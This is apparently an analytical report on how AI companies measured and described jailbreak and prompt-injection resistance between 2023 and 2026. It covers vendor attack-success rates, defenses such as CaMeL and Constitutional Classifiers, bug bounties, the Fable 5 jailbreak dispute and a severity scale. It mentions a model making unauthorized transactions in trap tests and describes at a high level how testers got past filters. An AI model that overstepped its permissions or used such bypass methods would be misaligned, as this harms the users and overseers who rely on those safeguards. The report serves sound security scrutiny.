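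Automated attackers, once less effective than human testers, may now be more effective. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models. In a copy of a prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents. OpenAI chose the target and ran the comparison itself, but if the result is right, it is less reassuring when human testers find nothing than it would have been in 2025. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, so outsiders can't use it to check other companies' claims.

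### The rates that vendors publish

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model stopped 71% of prompt injections without extra safeguards and 89% with them. The figures have improved greatly since then, but the tests have also changed. The table converts all the figures to attack success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat reported several of the Anthropic results. The Astra results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that tests models for both companies.

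| Model | Test | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic's own | Each attack | 29%, or 11% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Early Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 1, 10 or 100 tries | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test | Each attack | 8.0%, or 1.4% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Controlling a screen | At least one success in 1 or 200 tries | 17.8%, 78.6% (57.1% in 200 with safeguards) |
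| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | Any success in 200 tries | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser, 129 scenarios | Any success reported | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 | At least one success in 15 tries | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Gray Swan, 2026 | At least one success in 15 tries | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan, 2026 | At least one success in 15 tries | 8.5% |
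| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | Each attack | 0.21% |

Opus 4.5 has rates of 1.4% and 63%, and both can be right. Anthropic calculated the lower one as a share of all the attacks in its browser test, while Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of 100 strong attacks works. If every attack had the same independent 4.7% chance, then 100 tries would succeed

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

of the time. The actual 63% implies that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so nobody can work out the risk from repeated attacks by using the single-try rate alone. The type of work matters too. Attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 when it was writing code, but usually got through within 200 tries when it was controlling a screen.

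OpenAI was slower to test adaptively. In December 2025 it was still measuring GPT-5.2 against "known prompt injection attacks", two months after its staff helped write the paper criticizing such tests. It has since dropped two older tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. It now tests with GPT-Red and also uses its attacks in training, generating new ones as the model improves. This resembles the adversarial training that held up for image classifiers, which Nasr and colleagues name as the only kind of training against attacks that has a good record.

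Training and testing a defense with the same kind of attacker makes it look stronger than it would against an unfamiliar one. Astra's 0.21% attack success rate would be about 3% over 15 independent tries, but Gray Swan measured 8.5%. Even that figure may be low. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from contests held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the test was static even though it allowed 15 tries.

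Failure rates also depend on the kind of injection tested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material. Indirect attacks are the main danger to an agent's owner.

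Google had published no success rates for prompt injection attacks on its Gemini 3 models by June 2026, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports that outside tests found rates as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on the benchmark where Opus 4.5 reached 63%. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6% on another benchmark, compared with 10.7% for Opus 4.6.

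### Whether 99% is enough

When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, has long argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security. Nobody would accept a database that blocked only 99% of malicious commands, because attackers would look for the commands that got through and then use them everywhere.

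An attacker can put the same hidden text in front of many agents. If a million agents read it and Astra's 0.21% rate applied, about 2,100 would follow it. The rate for any one text could be far higher or lower because some attacks work much better than others, and an attacker would choose the most effective. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

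The usual defense is to limit an agent's permissions, so that it can do only what they allow even if it obeys an injected instruction, and to have it ask the user before doing anything serious. OpenAI tested agents on office tasks full of traps, such as ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in only 7.4% when it had a written policy on when to ask the user. For Astra the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tests mostly measured carelessness, so they don't show how well confirmations stop an attacker. A model that has fallen for an injection may also ignore the policy.

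User confirmation is more reliable when software outside the model requires it. According to Blockchain.News, OpenAI's Safe Url feature detects when ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the exact data and requires approval. But users who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, and Willison thinks it is unfair to expect non-programmers to recognize an attack.

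### Guarantees by design

Willison's objection is much weaker against a defense that does not depend on the model noticing the attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The other reads emails and web pages but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each action.

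Suppose a user asks the agent to find and pay a plumber's invoice. CaMeL writes the program for this task before either of its models reads the email, so hidden text in the email can't add a step that forwards the user's bank statements. But the account number has to come from the email, and a forged invoice could contain a thief's account number. CaMeL stops that payment only if its policy requires, for example, that the user confirm any account number from an outsider. It also can't stop false statements in an email from producing a false summary.

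Like the proof for seL4, CaMeL's guarantee depends on the software matching its assumptions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and that some Python features make it hard to prove where data can flow.

The guarantee makes an agent somewhat less useful. In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Because the program is written first, someone also has to document the format of every tool's output in advance, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls a modest, one-time job. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a different layer of enforced permissions reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person granting approvals.

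Nasr and colleagues did not run their automated attack on CaMeL and similar designs because hidden text could not affect the agent's plan in most of their scenarios, so the attack was bound to fail there. This is better evidence of security than an attack that was tried and failed, but it covers only tasks that an agent can plan before it reads anything, which excludes requests such as "Read this email and do what it asks."

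Buyers can't tell from a paper's own description whether a defense's guarantee holds regardless of how the model behaves. MELON's title calls it a "provable defense", and StruQ describes its approach as "safe-by-design". Both defenses still depended on how a trained model would react to hostile text, and adaptive attacks succeeded against MELON up to 95% of the time and against StruQ every time. Buyers can learn more by checking whether ordinary software would still block the action if the model did exactly what the attacker wanted.

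*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* says that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees. A company that wants an agent to browse the web and choose its own next steps therefore has to rely on measurements of how often its defense stops attacks, and limit what the agent can spend, send or delete when the defense fails.

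## Safeguard claims by AI companies, 2023 to May 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that the model was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5. Because the figure was relative, readers could not tell how often GPT-4 still answered such requests. GPT-4 would have answered 9% of them if GPT-3.5 had answered half, but less than 2% if GPT-3.5 had answered a tenth.

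When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed. Wired reported the next month that Alex Polyakov, head of the security firm Adversa AI, had bypassed GPT-4's safeguards in a couple of hours. His success does not refute the 82% claim, which held only as a comparison with GPT-3.5.

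In May 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute) published tests of leading models under attack. Its staff wrote one simple attack for each of four models, adjusted it on a few harmful questions and then tried it on others. Without an attack, the models refused most questions, although one answered up to 28% of a private set. With an attack, every model answered almost every question at least once in five tries, with a range of 90% to 100% according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The attacks hardly reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so their answers to the harmful questions were probably correct too.

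AISI did not name the models, so nobody can compare these results with a particular company's claim. TechCentral.ie's *Popular LLMs are insecure, UK AI Safety Institute warns* (2024) called the safeguards "ineffective", which is a slight overstatement, because they stopped most people who asked without trying to bypass them.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic was meanwhile developing filters that would still work when the model failed to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary English, of the kinds of content the filters should allow or block. In an example from Anthropic's shorter summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

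A language model with no refusal training generates requests and answers for every category on the list. Other programs translate and reword them, and a model given descriptions of known jailbreaks generates new ones. The researchers add a large amount of harmless material and train two safeguard classifiers on all of it. They can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

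One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each word fragment, it estimates the probability p that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as any estimate passes a set threshold. The fate of an answer with T fragments therefore depends on

max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T).

A single high estimate is enough to stop a long, harmless answer. Lowering the threshold stops more jailbreaks but also interrupts more honest users.

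Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added by replaying a tenth of the prompts that human testers had written. These got harmful answers 16% of the time from a model with no safeguards and 14% of the time from one trained to refuse, so refusal training did little against people trying to get around it. Adding the first classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the second cut it to 0.5%. The rate without safeguards was low, probably because many testers had reworded the questions until they were no longer very harmful.

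### The first test

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. Participants knew how the system was built. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted only if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

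None of the 113 jailbreaks they submitted met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, none succeeded on more than five. Anthropic reported that "no universal jailbreak was discovered" in over 3,000 hours. That figure is cautious, since it is near the bottom of the researchers' range and their best estimate was 4,720 hours. Even the best estimate comes to only about 26 hours per active tester.

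One submission at first seemed to succeed because a programming error let testers see up to 128 more word fragments of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues left this jailbreak out because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair in a paper about classifiers, but someone who wants forbidden information can benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

The prototype also refused about 44% of all traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have sold it. The researchers then built a more practical version with a list limited to chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Some of those attempts used methods absent from the training data, but nobody adapted them to the finished filters. Human testers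 had spent thousands of hours on the prototype, but at publication the practical version had undergone only automated tests.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a set of its filters using eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer had enough detail to pass. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total.

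Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. The other two passed without a method general enough to qualify. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

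Real attackers would have some disadvantages that the participants did not. They would have no grader to tell them when an answer is right. Anthropic could also investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, or retrain the filters, which it left unchanged all week. However, real attackers would not be limited to seven days.

The winning jailbreaks were also awkward to use. Someone who had answered seven questions still needed at least three hours for the eighth. The answers that passed were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, although participants had no reason to improve an answer once it passed. On one of the eight questions, their average score was higher than the unguarded model's.

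### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic put filters of this kind on Claude Opus 4, its strongest model at the time. They were part of AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was that capable and was acting as a precaution. At first the filters covered only biological weapons (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025, footnote).

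Anthropic claimed that universal jailbreaks had become "significantly more difficult" to develop or obtain. It gave no figure for the new filters on Opus 4 and warned that the results of the February demonstration might not apply to them. The new filters were smaller than those in the demonstration, and Anthropic had set them to refuse fewer harmless requests. Internal and outside testers had already found a small number of jailbreaks that might work, and the company said it had a remedy for each.

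The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude 4 You: Safety and Alignment* that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, had found a universal jailbreak for Opus 4 in a six-hour test. He also reported that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny had got past the model on its first day, "at least for the basic stuff". Most topics had no special filter to get past. FAR.AI said in a newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of both Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and had worked with the companies to reduce the risks.

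Six hours is much less than 50, but FAR.AI employs professionals and attacked different filters. Anyone could already copy jailbreaks of unfiltered models, so FAR.AI's result does not refute Anthropic's relative claim, though that claim held only in its narrow wording.

### The January 2026 version

The first filters judged the request and the answer separately, so they could miss harm that was obvious only when the two were read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This was more secure but took 50% more compute, so they put a screen that needs little compute in front of it.

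In the final version, the screen is a linear probe. While Claude writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers for each word fragment. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. This costs almost nothing, because Claude has to compute the numbers anyway. About 5.5% of traffic looks suspicious enough for the probe to send it on to a full classifier, and the system then decides using

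final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four systems, again using eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gave.

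| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Users' traffic refused | Running cost (older filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

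Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the older filters worked on all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. One jailbreak of the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and took 100 hours to find. Nobody in the bounty program got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but according to a footnote, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

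The evidence for lower running costs is much stronger than the evidence for better security. At the older filters' rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If the final version were no better and each attempt were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That figure is rough because testers learn from earlier attempts, so the attempts aren't independent.

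Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary for general readers, describes the final version accurately but presents its history too favorably. It reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in early 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the older filters in the table, the drop is about a third. The summary mentions one universal jailbreak of the earlier generation, found in the public demonstration, but omits the four in the paper and the outside experts' success against the two-stage system.

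Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This did not reassure them much, because such a wide gap between the two suggests that attackers could develop jailbreaks that reduce performance less.

In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

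### What counts as universal

Before comparing any of these results, a reader has to know what each tester meant by a universal jailbreak.

| Tester | Questions | What the jailbreak had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 10 | Answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| Anthropic's public demonstration | 8 | Pass all eight with one general method |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 8 | Answer all eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
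| AISI | A range of harmful requests | Reliably get answers about as accurate as an unguarded model's |

In the demonstration, the pass mark ranged from 42% of an unguarded model's average score on one question to 91% on another. AISI requires more accuracy than Anthropic's half-detail rule does, but it doesn't require an answer to every question on a fixed list.

Whether a company reports a break can depend on how it words its definition of a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define one in general terms as a jailbreak that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a subject. Cunningham and colleagues cite that definition but write "a majority". The one serious weakness in their final version unlocked more than five questions out of eight, so it was a universal jailbreak under the definition in their introduction but not under the rule they applied in the test.

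FAR.AI has since switched to measuring what an attacker would spend on a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that this cost differs more than a hundredfold across four models, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the most expensive to break. A cost estimate is more informative than a finding that a model can be broken, because someone with enough time can break almost any system.

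### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. It also compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model and more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one.

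AISI calls this a 40-fold increase. Part of it arose because the expert broke the first model with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the second. The comparison also involves only two models and one team. It is still good evidence of progress, because a defense that forces attackers to invent a new attack has removed the easiest way in.

Progress was very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies said that one model took around five hours to break on biological weapons but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. A system card can describe a model as robust on the same day that people post its harmful answers online, because the card and the posts may concern different subjects.

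AISI found that a model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted attacks, although some researchers had expected smarter models to become harder to fool without special effort. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Differences in the test scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards. A buyer therefore can't assume that a company's newest and most capable model is also its best protected.

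### Whether a higher price is enough

Computer Weekly reported the encouraging half of AISI's findings in its headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Davies said that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take his team seven hours to break, but that defenders were still "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers, who were also improving.

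Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why partial protection might help. Suppose a weapon takes N steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is

0.6ᴺ,

or about 0.6% for ten steps. They present this as an illustration, and it is probably too hopeful. It treats every step as a separate gamble, but a jailbreak that works on one question is more likely to work on the next, and an attacker who fails can try again.

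Hiring an expert to break these safeguards would cost little. At an assumed $100 an hour, breaking the weaker of AISI's two models would cost about $17 and the stronger about $700. Winners of Anthropic's demonstration averaged 50 hours, which would cost $5,000 at the same rate. Anthropic expects a weapons project to take weeks or months, so spending a few days on a jailbreak would not delay a well-organized group much.

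AISI expects that a lone novice would need far longer than its experts to find a jailbreak, and every failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice the account. The novice's best hope is that an expert publishes a working jailbreak, as happened with the first of AISI's two models. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its filters in one to ten days, but that a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix. If companies fix vulnerabilities quickly, the added difficulty of finding jailbreaks gives real protection against beginners, but it is only a modest obstacle to a group with skilled help.

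### Models that anyone can download

A company can repair its filters only if the model runs on computers the company controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can switch off any separate filters and cheaply undo the model's training to refuse, and the developer can't recall or repair downloaded copies.

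In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But three attacks that needed no advanced expertise succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject. They took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of the attackers' time, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

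The 15-minute attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. Struppek and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's own online service. The company could therefore still protect that service by adding filters, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Filters would not protect downloaded copies of the published weights, on which a jailbreak will work for as long as people use those copies.

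AISI reports early evidence that leaving some dangerous material out of a model's training data can prevent it from learning harmful skills, but it is not yet clear how well this works in practice. Without such a method, making the best closed models harder to jailbreak mainly delays misuse. Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, so a dangerous skill that only a well-guarded model has today will eventually appear in models with weak safeguards or none. AISI calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer". In late 2025, it estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

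## Launch claims for AI models, June to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to sell to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend important systems. It hoped to offer everyone a model of that strength once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after the April decision.

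On 9 June, Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5, and gave approved organizations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. The main difference is a set of filters on Fable 5 for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. The hacking filters use the same two-stage design as the last version of Constitutional Classifiers. When the filters flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

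### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

Anthropic said at launch that the new safeguards were "robust enough for a general release", a judgment that no single jailbreak could refute. Its specific claims about jailbreaks all concerned hacking. The best known was that more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing had produced a null result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, though most readers would have assumed they were attacking Fable 5. Several other testers also tested this substitute.

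| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that each unlocked one simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's filters | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, then parts of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |
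| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one jailbreak, and about five more looking for a universal one | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser and completed some simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | The filters | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware written |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Not stated | Completed none of the tasks |

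The public bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. In the earlier program that Cunningham and colleagues described, testers found four universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's older weapons filters in 695,000 attempts. If the new hacking filters had been no better than those, the chance of finding none in 100,000 attempts would still have been about

exp(−100,000 × 4 / 695,000) ≈ 56%.

For the 2,000 private submissions, it would have been 99%. The comparison is rough because the two programs had different subjects and rules, but it shows how little a search of this size can rule out. Anthropic also listed several limits, including that participants could not run automated attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filters had blocked it.

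News reports left out these details. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* described the 1,000 hours as a test of Fable 5's own safeguards. Quartz (2026) reported "thousands of hours", a larger total that also includes hours from government and private testers.

AISI's result was more informative. Its staff took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar jailbreak might have counted as universal in Anthropic's 2025 tests of its weapons filters, where a jailbreak had to get answers to a list of questions. For hacking, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it unlocked most or all tasks, including long ones in which the model takes many actions. That makes sense because breaking into a network takes many steps, but it means "no universal jailbreak" described different achievements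 in 2025 and 2026. AISI was still testing at launch and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took to find.

Anthropic also says in the system card that it expects the filters to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This estimate is imprecise, but a universal jailbreak found in an afternoon would refute it. AISI found its single-question jailbreak that quickly, but it did not meet Anthropic's definition of universal.

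The best support for the claim that Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors came from Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Claude with no refusal training. It could take up to 400 turns on each task and back up or start again when blocked. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. An unnamed outside partner also found, though only in a static test, that Fable 5 complied with none of its single hacking requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks.

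The improvement was limited to the subjects the new filters covered. When Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas without any jailbreak, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time through the API, slightly less often than Opus 4.8, at 97.46%.

### The first three days

Soon after the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what were supposedly the model's hidden instructions.

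Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that this does not switch off the separate filters. Anthropic also said that some of the answers came from another model. This is plausible, since Opus 4.8 handles flagged requests, but only Anthropic has the records to prove it. The new filters do not cover psychological manipulation, so an answer about it would not show that they had failed.

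Researchers at Amazon reported getting Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

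### Three views of the Amazon report

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said it had seen only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no AI company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

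On the day of the launch, Anthropic's system card already distinguished universal jailbreaks from those that unlock a single task, so the company did not invent the difference to excuse a failure. Its statement left out one piece of evidence, the code for exploiting a flaw, which the company did not describe until 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then it had given the same problem to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight had produced the same demonstration.

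The administration cited its national security powers, but Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Unnamed sources described some of the administration's thinking. One suggested, in an Axios article that Willison quoted, that the dispute might end once "everyone feels safe, secure and happy" and officials no longer felt dismissed. That condition gives outsiders no standard for judging the next model.

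A better argument for the order is that nobody can tell within a few days how much further a narrow jailbreak can be extended. AISI had taken about two days to turn answers to single questions into parts of longer attacks. A government that believed the full model could help foreign hackers had some reason to act before investigating. But that argument supports only a short suspension, and it would apply equally to any model with similar abilities.

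Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. She read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her. She said Fable 5 refused a more direct request but then helped repair faulty code, and that further manual work turned its output into tests of the repairs. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended". In her own post, she argued that defenders need exactly this help every day and that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

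Her defense implies that Fable 5's filters needed no correction, but Anthropic treated the finding as a minor bypass and set about blocking it.

### The new filter

On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure comes from a static test of one known attack. Anthropic also reported that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's assessment conflicts with the government's order, which had treated the filters as inadequate.

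The company acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Before the change, the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Moussouris had predicted the extra false alarms, since a filter that blocks this technique must also block some legitimate repair work.

Anthropic had already set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filters should then unlock little of use to an attacker. In Anthropic's view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June had stayed within the margin or gone only slightly beyond it.

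In early July Anthropic published a list of what the filters were supposed to stop. For instance, the filters should block all help with ransomware, but block searches for software flaws only when other widely available models could not find those flaws. The list makes future disputes easier to settle, but not the one over Amazon's report, because Anthropic wrote the list afterward and the report fits squarely into its low-risk category.

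### A scale for jailbreaks

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on 3 July that Anthropic had also published a draft scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale applies only to hacking and has four criteria:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
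- Breadth measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

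Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

The finding in Amazon's report that took Fable 5 offline would probably get a CJS-0, the lowest rating on the scale, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things. That rating may well be right, but it shows that the scale favors Anthropic's side of the argument. An official worried about what else the technique might unlock would want to give more weight to uncertainty.

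One objection is that companies would be grading their own failures. A company that receives a report of a jailbreak must decide which other models to compare its own with, how similar their answers are and how much skill the attack took. Each of these choices can lower the score, and the company has a commercial reason to want a low one. Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers may raise a score but never lower it below the calculated level. This prevents a company from explaining away a bad score later, but it doesn't correct a calculated score that was too low to begin with. The partners named in the announcement are a limited check because they sell AI models too.

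Scoring a jailbreak by comparison with rival models creates a further problem. If a rival model is equally good at hacking and has hardly any safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-protected model gives an attacker nothing new and scores zero. That score fairly measures the added danger, but it lets a company cite a careless competitor as evidence that its own failure was harmless.

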